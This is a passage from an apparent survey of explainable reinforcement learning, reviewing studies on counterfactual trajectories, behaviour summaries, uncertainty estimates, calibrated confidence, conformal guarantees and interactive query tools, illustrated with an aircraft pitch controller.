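In a flight simulator, a test pilot could act as the exploration policy by pulling the nose up, reducing the thrust and then engaging the controller. Since the exploration policy only takes actions that the environment allows, the agent always ends up in a state it could actually reach. If engineers placed the simulated aircraft in arbitrary states, some of the failures they found could never happen in flight.

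Ideally, the recordings would resemble the runs the agent will produce in its new conditions. Nobody knows those conditions in advance, so by default the method spreads the starting points evenly over all the states it can reach. A user who knows which states are likely can concentrate the starting points on those.

Frost and colleagues tested the idea on Mechanical Turk workers with an agent that moved around four connected rooms. Each participant watched ten recordings and answered ten questions. One group saw random recordings that began in the agent's training room, another saw moments from that room when the agent strongly favoured one action, and a third saw counterfactual trajectories. Some participants had to pick the agent's real behaviour in a different room from three videos. Others had to judge whether the agent would succeed from a given starting point.

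| Recordings | Picked the agent's real behaviour | Judged success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Strongly favoured actions | 15% | 64% |
| Counterfactual trajectories | 36% | 69% |

Each group had ten people in the first task and 17 to 21 in the second. The advantage of the counterfactual trajectories was statistically significant in the first task but not in the second.

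The 4% is far below the 33% that guessing would have given. The agent usually succeeded in its training room and usually failed in the test room, and one of the two false videos showed a policy that always succeeded. People who had just watched the agent succeed repeatedly probably chose that one. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. Watching good behaviour in training therefore seems to have made people's predictions worse than if they had seen nothing.

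The counterfactual trajectories removed that illusion, but participants who saw them scored 36%, barely above guessing, even though they had seen the agent in the room they were asked about. The results of the second task are also weaker than they look. Each of its two agents could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always answered "fail" would have scored about 75%, more than any of the three groups.

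Frost and colleagues suggest that Mechanical Turk workers had too little experience and time, and that developers might do better. Pilots in training would have more of both. But the researchers could program an ideal exploration policy by hand, which made the experiment easier in one way, and nobody could do that for an aircraft.

The method would not have exposed the CoinRun agent's flaw, because an exploration policy can take the character to any part of a level but can't move the coin. Frost and colleagues accept that their recordings are unlikely to help with states that are unreachable in training, unless the agent represents those states much like familiar ones. They also expect little benefit when the environment responds differently everywhere, such as when ice forms on an aircraft's wings. Engineers would have to simulate the ice to show users how the agent behaves in those conditions.

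### Ordinary moments and rare ones

Rather than steer the agent anywhere, Sequeira and Gervasio search its existing record for moments worth showing. Their *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* looks for several kinds:

- situations the agent has met very often or very rarely
- situations where it nearly always chose the same action, or spread its choices over many
- minima and maxima, which are situations the agent values no more, or no less, than anything that can follow directly
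- the most likely sequence of actions from a minimum to a maximum

The spread of choices has a simple measure. If the agent chose action $i$ in a share $p_i$ of its visits to a state, and $N$ actions were possible, the evenness is

$$\xi=-\frac{\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}{\ln N}$$

The score for a state is 0 if the agent always took the same action there and 1 if it chose every action equally often. A pitch controller that held the elevator still in 98% of its visits to a state and used two other commands in 1% each would score 0.10. If it used the three commands in 40%, 35% and 25% of visits, it would score 0.98. In the experiment, the counts included training, so a state could also score high because the agent had taken a long time to learn what to do there.

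The experiment used Frogger, a game in which frogs cross a road and then a river. One agent played well and reached level 4.6 on average. A second could see cars from so far away that it became overcautious. It often ran out of moves and averaged level 2. A third lost 10,000 points for each death in the river, twice what it could gain by getting a frog across, and never got past level 1.

Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people and kept the answers of 77. Each person saw six of 11 kinds of video summary, with the three agents shown side by side and described only as "players". Participants answered questions about each player, such as whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The researchers then compared the pattern of answers across the three agents with the agents' real results. They measured the difference as a divergence from 0, where the patterns matched,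 to 1, the greatest possible mismatch.

| Summary | Divergence: reaching advanced levels | Divergence: needing help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Frequent and rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima and maxima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One sequence from a minimum to a maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |

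People who saw only frequent situations judged very well which players could reach advanced levels and very badly which ones needed help. People who saw only rare situations showed the opposite pattern. A summary split evenly between the two worked well for both questions. A more varied summary, with six kinds of clip, did badly and left people least confident. The single sequence did well on both questions and left people most confident. This suggests that a pilot with little time might learn more from one complete stall recovery than from a mix of clips.

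People could not tell from any of the summaries, even the better ones, what was wrong with the agent that avoided the river. They thought it needed practice everywhere, but its main difficulty was jumping onto the logs. Sequeira and Gervasio also warn that users may extrapolate beyond the clips they have seen.

The method can help with operating limits, because a list of rarely met situations shows a certifier where the agent has little experience. But the list can only include situations the agent has met at least once. The CoinRun agent never met a coin in the middle of a level, so the list would have left that situation out.

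### Searching for situations that never occurred

A program can also invent situations. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a neural network to compress 10,000 game screens into 100 numbers each and to rebuild the screens from the numbers. New numbers then produce new screens. A second program adjusts the numbers until the agent's Q-values for the screen meet some condition. To find situations in which the agent sees no good way out, it looks for screens that make this quantity as low as possible:

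$$T^-(q)=\frac{\sum_i q_i e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}$$

This is a smoothed version of the highest Q-value, and a larger $\beta$ brings it closer to the true maximum. If the best action has a low value, every action does. Another term keeps the numbers close to typical ones so the screens stay realistic.

Rupprecht and colleagues studied a driving agent trained in a simulator where pedestrians crossed the road carefully. They generated 16 situations from which the agent expected little reward. The images contained other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The researchers suspected that the agent had not learned how serious hitting someone would be. When they moved it to a simulator where people crossed while looking at their phones, it ran them over.

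Something missing from the images revealed the fault, and only someone who knows the task will notice such an absence. This is a reason to involve end users. If a certifier with flying experience saw no near-stalls among the situations a pitch controller rates worst, they would recognise a problem that a machine-learning specialist might miss. Sixteen images are a small sample, though, so the test with distracted pedestrians was essential.

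In the submarine game Seaquest, the program generated screens on which the agent favoured each action in turn. Screens with low oxygen came up for every action, although surfacing was the only sensible response. The researchers then watched the agent play and found that it mostly died of suffocation. They admit that someone could have discovered this from the 10,000 recorded screens, but inspecting a handful of generated ones took much less work.

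Generated situations can go beyond the agent's experience. In the driving simulator, 73% of the generated images differed from the closest training image in more than a fifth of their pixels. But a generated image may show something that could never happen, so Frost and colleagues prefer to reach unfamiliar states through permitted actions. Rupprecht and colleagues interpreted all the images themselves, so their results don't show whether pilots or certifiers would spot the same gaps.

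### Working out what the agent is trying to do

A user who knows an agent's goal can predict much of what it will do in situations they haven't seen. Anyone who knew that the CoinRun agent was heading for the right-hand end would have correctly predicted what it did when the coin moved. The goal-identification experiment by Towers and colleagues is therefore relevant to transferability as well as overconfidence. Even with the best explanation, the video of a similar moment in training, people chose the right goal only about half the time. The most successful participant answered nine of the 16 questions correctly.

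With the video, people did best on the agent that hunted energy pills and ghosts, at 69%. For the agent that ate dots, slightly more answers named pills and ghosts than named dots. Towers and colleagues conclude that the video worked least well where the strategies for two goals overlapped, which is a milder form of the difficulty in CoinRun. Participants' knowledge of AI or of Ms. Pac-Man did not predict how well they did. The two explanations with the best scores were both the lead researcher's own methods.

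The experiment has a more basic limitation as a test of prediction, because it treats the training reward as the agent's true goal. For the CoinRun agent, "reach the coin" would have counted as correct and "reach the end" as wrong, even though believing the first led to bad predictions. To find out whether an explanation reveals an agent's limits, researchers have to change the conditions and compare people's predictions with what the agent then does, as Frost and colleagues did.

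*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) instead tests whether people who are not AI experts can identify which features of an agent's surroundings caused it to do something unexpected or undesirable. The agent gathers ingredients and uses kitchen devices to complete a recipe. Identifying the cause is close to what a pilot has to do after a strange manoeuvre, and it makes it possible to predict when the behaviour will happen again.

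One of the study's hypotheses is that explanations will increase people's trust in the agent, but a single trust rating can't show how trust varies between situations. For example, a pilot who learns that a blocked airspeed sensor caused a dive should trust the controller less in icing conditions and about as much as before in warm, dry air.

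## Can the agent show how sure it is?

A pilot flying into icing conditions would like the controller to show when its commands have become less reliable. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cover this under confidence, which they base on robustness, stability and information about the model's working regime. They warn that an unstable model can't support trustworthy interpretations. But they don't say what the information about the working regime should measure, and a single "confidence" figure could mean several different things.

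Suppose the pitch controller is flying an approach in strong gusts. The gusts make the outcome partly random, so the same command may lead to a smooth landing one day and a hard one the next. The agent may also lack the knowledge to handle gusts this strong, because it never trained in them. The probability of a successful landing depends on both the randomness and how well the agent handles unfamiliar conditions. The explanation would also be unstable if a one-knot change in airspeed changed the stated reason for the same command from "comfort" to "tracking".

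An agent can be uncertain because outcomes are random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) explains that more data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. A certifier can therefore ask for more training flights if the agent lacks knowledge, but should require wider safety margins if outcomes are random.

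### Why a high Q-value can hide a crash

A Q-value is the average total reward over everything that might happen next. Imagine that one command to an aircraft's elevator always leads to a total reward of −10. Another leads to −1 on 99 flights out of 100, but on the other flight the aircraft crashes and the total is −901. Both commands have a Q-value of −10, so a chart of Q-values would show no difference.

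A strong preference for one action is no better as a sign of certainty. Some agents choose at random, with probabilities that favour higher Q-values:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/T}}$$

An engineer sets the "temperature" $T$, which changes how often the agent picks the better command even when the agent has learned nothing more about flying. If two commands have Q-values of 0.7 and 0.6, the agent picks the better one 60% of the time when $T$ is 0.25 and 88% of the time when $T$ is 0.05.

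A high average reward can hide a high risk of collision, as experiments by Hoel and colleagues show. Their agent drove a simulated 12-metre truck across a junction where obstacles hid the crossing traffic. It gained 10 points for crossing and lost 10 for a collision or a near miss. When traffic was sparse, an agent trained by ordinary deep Q-learning drove through at full speed whenever it saw no other vehicle. This earned the highest average reward but caused a collision in about one test run in ten.

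Distributional RL learns the whole range of possible returns instead of only their average. Let $Z_\tau(s,a)$ be the return that the outcome falls below with probability $\tau$. The average of $Z_\tau$ over all values of $\tau$ is the usual Q-value. A cautious agent can instead average over only the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, a quantity called conditional value at risk:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim U(0,\alpha)}\left[Z_\tau(s,a)\right]$$

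For the worst 5% of flights, the two elevator commands above score −10 and −181, which makes the difference obvious. Hoel and colleagues trained one agent to consider all outcomes and another to consider only the worse half:

| Agent | Runs with a collision | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep Q-learning | 10.7% | 15.9 s |
| Distributional, all outcomes | 10.8% | 15.8 s |
| Distributional, worse half | 0.1% | 24.0 s |

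The first two agents drove almost identically, but the second had also learned the range of outcomes. In an example that ended in a collision, its estimates included a small chance of a negative return. An engineer could have shown that chance to a user, whereas the first agent estimated only an average.

The researchers also tried a limit on the variance of the predicted returns. When the chosen action's variance exceeded the limit, the truck stopped before the junction if it still could. In dense traffic, the distributional agent collided in 1.7% of runs without a limit and in none with the strictest one, but its average crossing time rose from 33 to 61 seconds. The simulated cars ignored the truck, which made collisions more common.

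An aircraft can't stop and wait, so a pitch controller would need a different fallback, such as a conventional autopilot or the pilot. Variance is also a crude warning for a pilot, because it rises whether the outcome might be much better or much worse than average.

### How several networks can reveal ignorance

A distributional agent uses its training to estimate the range of possible outcomes, so in an unfamiliar state the whole range may be wrong. To detect this, engineers can train several networks, called an ensemble, on different samples of the same experience. The networks should agree in states where they had plenty of data and may disagree in others.

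Here are invented estimates from five networks of the Q-value of holding the elevator still:

| State | Five estimates | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean wings, often seen in training | −5.1, −4.9, −5.0, −5.2, −4.8 | −5.0 | 0.14 |
| Iced wings, never seen in training | −2.0, −11.0, −4.0, −7.0, −1.0 | −5.0 | 3.63 |

The averages are the same, so an ordinary Q-value chart would not show the problem. If engineers had set a limit of 1 on the standard deviation, the iced wings would trigger a warning.

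Networks can also agree by accident where they have no data. To make this less likely, Hoel and colleagues used a method that adds a fixed random network to each trained one:

$$Q_k=\text{trained}_k+\beta\times\text{random}_k$$

Here $k$ is the network's number in the ensemble, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the random part, which stays fixed during training. Each trained part learns to compensate for its own random part where there is plenty of data, but elsewhere the random parts make the networks' estimates differ.

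The researchers trained ten such networks with crossing cars that drove at up to 15 metres per second, then tested them with cars at up to 25. Without a limit on disagreement, collisions increased significantly as the cars got faster. With a strict limit, collisions fell almost to zero, but the truck more often waited until the run timed out.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) combines an ensemble with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Engineers normally use dropout only in training. If they leave it on afterwards, the same network gives slightly different answers to the same input each time, and the spread serves as another estimate of ignorance. Lütjens and colleagues ran five networks 20 times each, which gave 100 estimates in about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for a controller that acts 20 times a second.

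Their simulated vehicle had to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. The networks estimated the collision probability $P$ for each of 11 possible manoeuvres $u$, and the vehicle chose the manoeuvre with the lowest cost:

$$u^{*}=\arg\min_u\left(\lambda_v\mathrm{Var}[P]+\lambda_c\mathbb{E}[P]+\lambda_g t_{\text{goal}}\right)$$

The three terms penalise disagreement about a collision, the average estimated chance of one, and the time needed to reach the goal. The vehicle therefore keeps away from an obstacle that the networks disagree about, even if their average estimate is low. The researchers then altered the vehicle's observations in ways it had not met in training:

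| Condition | Total variance over the 11 manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 |
| Noise added | 0.82 |
| Obstacle's velocity hidden | 1.37 |
| A fifth of observations dropped | 1.93 |
| Obstacle's position hidden | 2.41 |

A probability can't have a variance above 0.25, so the total could not go much above 2.75. When the obstacle's position was hidden, the networks disagreed almost as much as they could. In three of the four altered conditions, the vehicle had fewer collisions than one that ignored disagreement. It had about as many in the fourth, where observations were dropped.

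These tests changed only what the vehicle could observe. To test a change in the obstacles' behavior, Lütjens and colleagues trained the vehicle with obstacles that cooperated to avoid a collision, then used ones that didn't. The disagreement between the networks did not rise significantly. They suggest that the networks may have been unable to tell the two kinds of obstacle apart, or that dropout may underestimate uncertainty. A person would have considered the situation new, but the warning would not have gone off. Five networks all trained on sea-level runways could fail in the same way at a mountain airport, because they might all have learned to use height above the sea.

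### What does "a 90% chance of success" mean?

A percentage seems to need no explanation, unlike a variance, which means little to most pilots. *Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) proposed three ways to calculate a robot's probability of success. The robot could then explain that it grabbed an object because doing so gave it a 59% chance of finishing the task, compared with 38% for moving left.

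One method uses counts from training. For each action in each state, it divides the number of times the action was part of a successful run by the total number of times the robot took it. The program has to store every step, which is impractical for large problems.

Another method learns the probability alongside the Q-values:

$$\mathbb{P}(s,a)\leftarrow\mathbb{P}(s,a)+\alpha\left(\varphi+\mathbb{P}(s',a')-\mathbb{P}(s,a)\right)$$

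Here $\varphi$ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. There is no discount factor, so a late success counts as much as an immediate one.

The cheapest method converts the Q-value directly. If the only reward is $R$ for finishing, $n$ steps from now, then $Q\approx R\gamma^n$, so the Q-value indicates how far away the goal is. Cruz and colleagues turn that distance into a percentage:

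$$\hat P=(1-\sigma)\left(\tfrac12\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R}+1\right)$$

They cut off results below 0 or above 1, and $\sigma$ is the known share of randomness in the robot's movements.

The conversion gives a lower chance of success when the agent is farther from its goal, even if the agent never fails. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that never fails and is ten steps from its goal has a Q-value of 35% of the final reward, which the formula converts to a 77% chance of success. With a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives 98%. The true chance is 100% in both cases. A pilot who saw 77% might take over from a controller that was certain to succeed.

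Cruz and colleagues compared the converted percentages with the counts from training in a task where a robot moved between rooms. When the robot's movements were fully predictable, the two typically differed by eight to ten percentage points. The two methods roughly agree, but the counts include the robot's early failures and random exploratory moves. To find out whether either method is accurate, researchers would have to compare its percentages with how often the robot succeeds after training.

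The formula also fails if the Q-value is negative and the final reward is positive, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. A controller that receives only penalties has no final reward to compare the Q-value with. *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios* (Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter, 2022) adds a rescaling step so that the method can handle negative and very small Q-values. Rescaling makes the calculation possible, but it can't add information about risk that the Q-values lack.

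People like explanations that give the agent's probability of success as a percentage. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) asked online workers to rate the usefulness of robots' explanations from 0 to 10, and analysed the answers of 183 of them. The 84 people who knew least about machine learning rated explanations based on Q-values 1.94 on average, and those based on the probability of success 7.56. Among the 22 who considered themselves experts, the averages were 7.33 and 8.36.

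However, a sentence that cites "a Q-value of 0.744" is a weak baseline for comparison. The participants had no decision to make and could not tell whether the percentages were accurate, so a robot that exaggerated its chances might have scored just as well. In one scenario, the robot gave a 95.8% chance of success for a Q-value of 0.744, although the published formula gives 93.6%.

### Checking stated chances against results

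An agent's stated probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the events happen. For example, landings given an 80% chance of success should succeed about 80% of the time. This is different from calibrated trust, which is a property of the user.

Suppose engineers record a controller's stated chance of success before each of 350 simulated approaches, with these invented results:

| Stated chance | Approaches | Successes | Observed rate |
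|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 188 | 94% |
| 80% | 100 | 62 | 62% |
| 60% | 50 | 20 | 40% |

The controller is well calibrated when it states 95% and much too optimistic otherwise. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights each by its number of approaches:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\left|\text{stated}_b-\text{observed}_b\right|$$

The average error is 8.6 percentage points, which looks tolerable only because most of the approaches were easy. On the difficult ones, where a pilot most needs the agent's confidence figure, it is off by 18 or 20 points.

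Good calibration isn't enough either. The controller succeeded on 270 of the 350 approaches, so if it had stated 77% confidence before every approach, it would have had almost no calibration error. But the same figure every time would be useless for deciding which approaches to watch closely.

Engineers would have trouble making this check on real flights, because a pilot who sees a low figure may take over, and then nobody learns whether the controller would have succeeded. A simulator avoids that problem, but checking a very high figure takes a great many simulated flights, as does showing that crashes are rare.

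### Guarantees that depend on familiar conditions

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without requiring a correct model of the uncertainty. It starts with any program $f$ that predicts some quantity $y$, such as the aircraft's lowest speed in the next ten seconds. Engineers measure its errors on flights that they did not use for training and choose a margin $\hat q$ large enough to cover most of them. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) gives the basic form:

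$$\hat q=\mathrm{Quantile}_{1-\delta}\left(|y_i-f(x_i)|\right),\qquad \mathbb{P}\left(|y-f(x)|\leq\hat q\right)\geq1-\delta$$

Suppose there are 99 such flights and the engineers want 90% coverage. They sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, say 4 knots. If the next flight is comparable with the others, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than 4 knots. The display could then show a predicted lowest speed of 122 knots as "118 to 126".

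The 90% applies to flights as a whole. If nine approaches in ten are calm, the guarantee can hold even though the prediction is wrong on every gusty one. It also applies only if the new flight comes from the same conditions as the 99. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which concerns mathematical optimisation and not RL, proves how far a change of conditions can weaken such a guarantee:

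$$\mathbb{P}(\text{guarantee holds})\geq1-\alpha-\rho$$

Here $\alpha$ is the permitted failure rate and $\rho$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If severe gusts never occurred in the test flights but occur on 20% of real flights, $\rho$ is at least 0.2, and a 90% guarantee falls to 70% or less.

Engineers can widen the margin in advance if they know how large the change could be. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* describes this approach for safety requirements written in a formal language. A program checks the worst case within the widened range and triggers a safety override if that case would break a requirement. If the aircraft in the example must stay above 110 knots, a margin of 4 knots would not trigger an override, but a margin of 13 knots would, because the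 speed could then be as low as 109 knots. A wider margin protects against more changes but also causes more false alarms.

An RL agent can change the conditions itself, because a new policy takes the aircraft into different states. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated for one policy isn't directly valid for the next. It adds an allowance for the change of policy:

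$$r_{j+1}\geq q_j+M_{j+1}$$

The old threshold is $q_j$, $M_{j+1}$ limits how much the errors can change under the new policy, and $r_{j+1}$ is the new safety margin. If an update changes the policy a lot, it may need such a large allowance that the margin is of little use. The manufacturer would then have to recalibrate with new flights.

Another approach gives more weight to the test flights that most resemble the new conditions. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), this requires quantities such as the ratio between the old and new probabilities of each situation. These are hard to estimate when each situation is described by many measurements, and errors in the estimates invalidate the guarantee. The paper's own method starts from a policy that already meets the safety requirement. A conventional autopilot may provide such a policy, but nobody can calculate the ratios for unforeseen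 conditions.

### Would the reason change if the flight barely did?

An explanation can also change when the agent's behaviour does not. Suppose comfort contributes 0.41 in favour of the chosen elevator command, altitude contributes 0.40 in favour, and tracking contributes 0.30 against. A minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons needed to settle the comparison, would list only comfort. If a tiny change in airspeed swapped the first two values, it would list only altitude. A pilot would then see a different reason for the same command, although the agent's calculation had hardly changed. Showing both reasons when they are nearly equal would avoid this.

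Engineers can change each measurement by less than the sensor's normal error and count how often the stated reason changes while the command stays the same. The explanation should still change when the command does, such as when a small drop in speed switches the command from "hold" to "lower the nose".

Retraining is a harder test, because an agent's estimated chance of success can change from one training to the next. In Cruz and colleagues' navigation task, a robot could reach its goal by either of two symmetrical routes. After 50 training runs in one experiment, the counting method gave a 70% chance of success for going right and 48% for going left. In another experiment, where the robot's movements were 10% random, it gave 51% for right and 69% for left. Cruz and colleagues attribute the reversal to which route the robot happened to explore first, not to the random movements. By 300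 runs, the figures for the two routes were similar in both experiments.

A user who asked the half-trained robots to explain identical routes would therefore have received opposite answers. A certifier could ask a manufacturer to train the controller several times and compare both the flying and the explanations. If five controllers fly alike but their explanations differ, the explanations may reflect chance differences in training more than the task.

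### Do people make better decisions with this information?

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, had 155 online workers each guide a simulated robot to a goal past craters that would trap it. They could steer it themselves, let it drive or abandon the task. Before some tasks, the interface showed the robot's confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". One group saw labels based on 100 simulated attempts at the task, while another saw labels chosen at random.

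Teams failed significantly less often with the informed reports than with no reports (p < .0001). They also abandoned more tasks, which may have been sensible, because they lost three points for abandoning a task and five for failing. If a team could only let the robot continue or give up, giving up was better whenever the chance of failure was above 60%. Two ratings of trust rose slightly, but neither change was statistically significant.

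People did more of the driving themselves when the robot's confidence report was bad and left more to the robot when it was good. They tended to follow the reports even when these were random. A confidence display can therefore change behaviour without being accurate, and an overconfident agent could lead people to rely on it at the wrong moment. The robot followed a planned route rather than a policy learned by RL, but the same danger applies to any agent that reports its own confidence.

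*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes a related experiment in which people supervised a simulated delivery robot. Participants who received two kinds of confidence report completed more deliveries on average than the other groups, but their trust was only slightly higher.

A report made before the task can also go out of date, for example when an aircraft takes off in clear air and meets ice an hour later. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) presents a quick statistical test that compares what the robot observes with what its model predicted. If the two differ too much, the robot reassesses its confidence.

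*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) studied a neural-network aid that helps pilots detect and handle icing. Operators often know only how reliable an aid is overall, which is little help in deciding whether to follow it in a given case. The study used a display that continually updated the system's confidence. According to a presentation published by NDIA, a US defence-industry association, the display showed both the current level and the recent trend, and improved trust calibration compared with giving only the overall reliability. The presentation also recommends showing cues about trust only when trust clearly needs correcting, which might help with pilots who stop reading a display that is always on.

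In another icing experiment, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with no aid, with a display that showed the icing condition, or with one that told them what to do. Either display helped when its information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if the display had told them what to do or the icing was unfamiliar.

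## Can the user question and correct the agent?

The icing displays showed pilots only what the designers had chosen. A pilot who sees the controller's confidence fall may also want to ask which condition caused the drop, or to stop the controller from moving the elevator so sharply. Both are forms of interactivity, which has three degrees. In the first, users can choose what the system explains, for instance by picking a moment in a recorded flight. In the second, they can hold a dialogue with the system, in which each answer leads to a more precise question. In the third, they can change how the agent behaves.

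A system can offer any of these without the others. For example, a pilot with a "gentler" switch could change how the controller flies without learning why it had been rough.

In the 1970s, users of the medical decision-support system MYCIN could ask it "why" and "how", and it replied with the rules it had applied (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025, *ASQ-IT*). A neural network has no such rules to show, so a program that answers questions about a neural-network agent has to use other sources, such as records of the agent's behaviour or simulations of what it would do.

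### Set questions about observed behaviour

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, let people ask a robot when or why it takes an action. For the pitch controller, their approach would work roughly like this:

1. Programmers define yes-or-no descriptions of a situation, called predicates, such as "the aircraft is slow".
2. A program records the agent's behaviour and notes which predicates were true at each action.
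3. The user asks a question in a set form, such as "When do you lower the nose?"
4. The program looks for a logical expression that covers most of the relevant moments, then turns it into a sentence.

Suppose the program has recorded 200 moments (the numbers are invented):

| Slow? | Above the approach path? | Nose lowered | Other command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40 | 2 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 27 |
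| No | Yes | 18 | 4 |
| No | No | 1 | 107 |

The controller lowered the nose 60 times, and the aircraft was above its approach path in 58 of those cases. Only six times was the aircraft above the path without the controller lowering the nose. Speed adds almost nothing to the explanation, so the answer would be "when the aircraft is above its approach path". That answer is short and nearly always right, but it leaves out the two cases a certifier would most like to hear about, when the controller lowered the nose although the aircraft was not above the path.

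Hayes and Shah applied their system to several kinds of controller, including deep RL, and presented it as a way to help non-experts find faults. Amitai and colleagues point out that the demonstrations used example cases and that the method accepts only a specific form of question.

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) raises two further objections. In a large problem, there are too many combinations of predicates and actions to follow. The answers also don't explain why the agent acts, since they report only that certain conditions and actions occur together. They don't show, for example, whether the controller is lowering the nose to get back to the path or because descending happened to earn more comfort reward in training.

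### Comparing the agent's plan with the user's

Van der Waa and colleagues therefore answer a "why" question by comparing consequences. Their example is an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. The user asks why it moves up and then right, instead of moving right until it hits a wall and then up. The program turns the user's alternative into a second policy by adding a bonus to the agent's own Q-values:

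$$Q_f(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+Q_I(s,a)$$

Here $Q_t$ holds the values the agent learned, $Q_I$ favours the actions in the question, and $Q_f$ is the result. If the pitch controller values lowering the nose at −4.0 and holding it at −6.0, a bonus of 2.2 for holding makes the second policy hold. The program works out the bonus by simulation and weights it by how far the simulated state $s_i$ lies from the present one, $s_t$:

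$$w(s_i,s_t)=e^{-\left(d(s_i,s_t)/\sigma\right)^2}$$

The weight is 0.37 at a distance of $\sigma$ and close to zero at $3\sigma$, so the agent gradually returns to its own policy. The program then simulates both policies, translates the results into predicates and outcomes the user knows, and reports the differences.

The second policy can still depart from the user's plan when doing so earns more reward in the long run. Van der Waa and colleagues count this as an advantage because the simulation then shows how the agent would really behave if someone nudged it towards the alternative. A pilot who asks "Why not hold the nose level for ten seconds?" might disagree, since the answer could describe a flight in which the controller held the nose level for only six seconds.

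The comparison can also leave out important consequences. One version of the program lists only the consequences that the agent's plan has and the user's lacks. If the pilot's alternative would have brought the aircraft back to the approach path, this version omits that fact. A fuller version lists the differences in both directions. The method can also follow only the most probable future. It then leaves out a gust that upsets one flight in a hundred, even though that gust might be the whole reason for the controller's caution.

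In a survey, 82 people saw example explanations and tended to prefer those of the whole policy to those of the next action. The survey measured preferences, so it can't show whether anyone understood the agent better.

*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) reports a user study in which people often preferred complete explanations to contrastive ones and never did worse with them, at least when the complete explanations were reasonably short. A contrastive explanation is shorter only if the two plans have much in common, and users must keep the shared part in mind themselves.

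### Asking to see a behaviour

With ASQ-IT, the user describes a kind of behaviour and gets video clips of the agent doing it instead of a text explanation. Amitai and colleagues first let people type what they wanted to see, but requests such as "The Frog can jump longer" were too ambiguous for a program to use, so they switched to drop-down menus. The user chooses how the clip starts, how it ends and what must stay the same or change in between. For a simulated motorway, the menus allow 30,000 queries.

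Before anyone asks a question, a program runs the agent in simulation, stores the runs and works out which predicates hold in every frame. It converts each query into a formula in temporal logic, which describes how conditions follow one another. If a condition must stay constant, the formula is

$$(\varphi_s\wedge\varphi_c)\wedge X(\varphi_c\,U\,\varphi_e)$$

where $\varphi_s$ describes the start, $\varphi_e$ the end and $\varphi_c$ the condition between them. $X$ means "from the next frame" and $U$ means "until". A pilot might choose "above the approach path" for the start, "on the path" for the end and "slow" for the condition. The program would then look for runs in which the aircraft starts high and slow and stays slow until it reaches the path. It reads forwards through a run until it finds a suitable ending, then backwards to find where the clip should begin. In a test of ten queries,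 the search took about 0.2 seconds on average and the whole process under two.

Forty online workers tested the menus, and the analysis covered 38 of these workers. They did not need training in logic to take part. After about ten minutes of instruction, participants matched queries with videos or descriptions in six multiple-choice questions with four options each. They did better than chance on every question and scored around 90% on four of them. About nine in ten wrong answers came from confusing being behind a car with being in front of it, or from ignoring the condition for the middle of the clip.

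The second study tested whether querying helps people find a fault. The car drove normally until it was in the second lane and just above another car on the screen, then tried to hit other vehicles. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning saw two videos of this and suggested what might trigger the change. They then tested their ideas, eight using ASQ-IT and five watching HIGHLIGHTS clips, which a program had selected as important.

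| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for first ideas, out of 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for final answer, out of 3 | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Exactly right in the end | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |
| Average clips watched while testing ideas | 30 | 47 |

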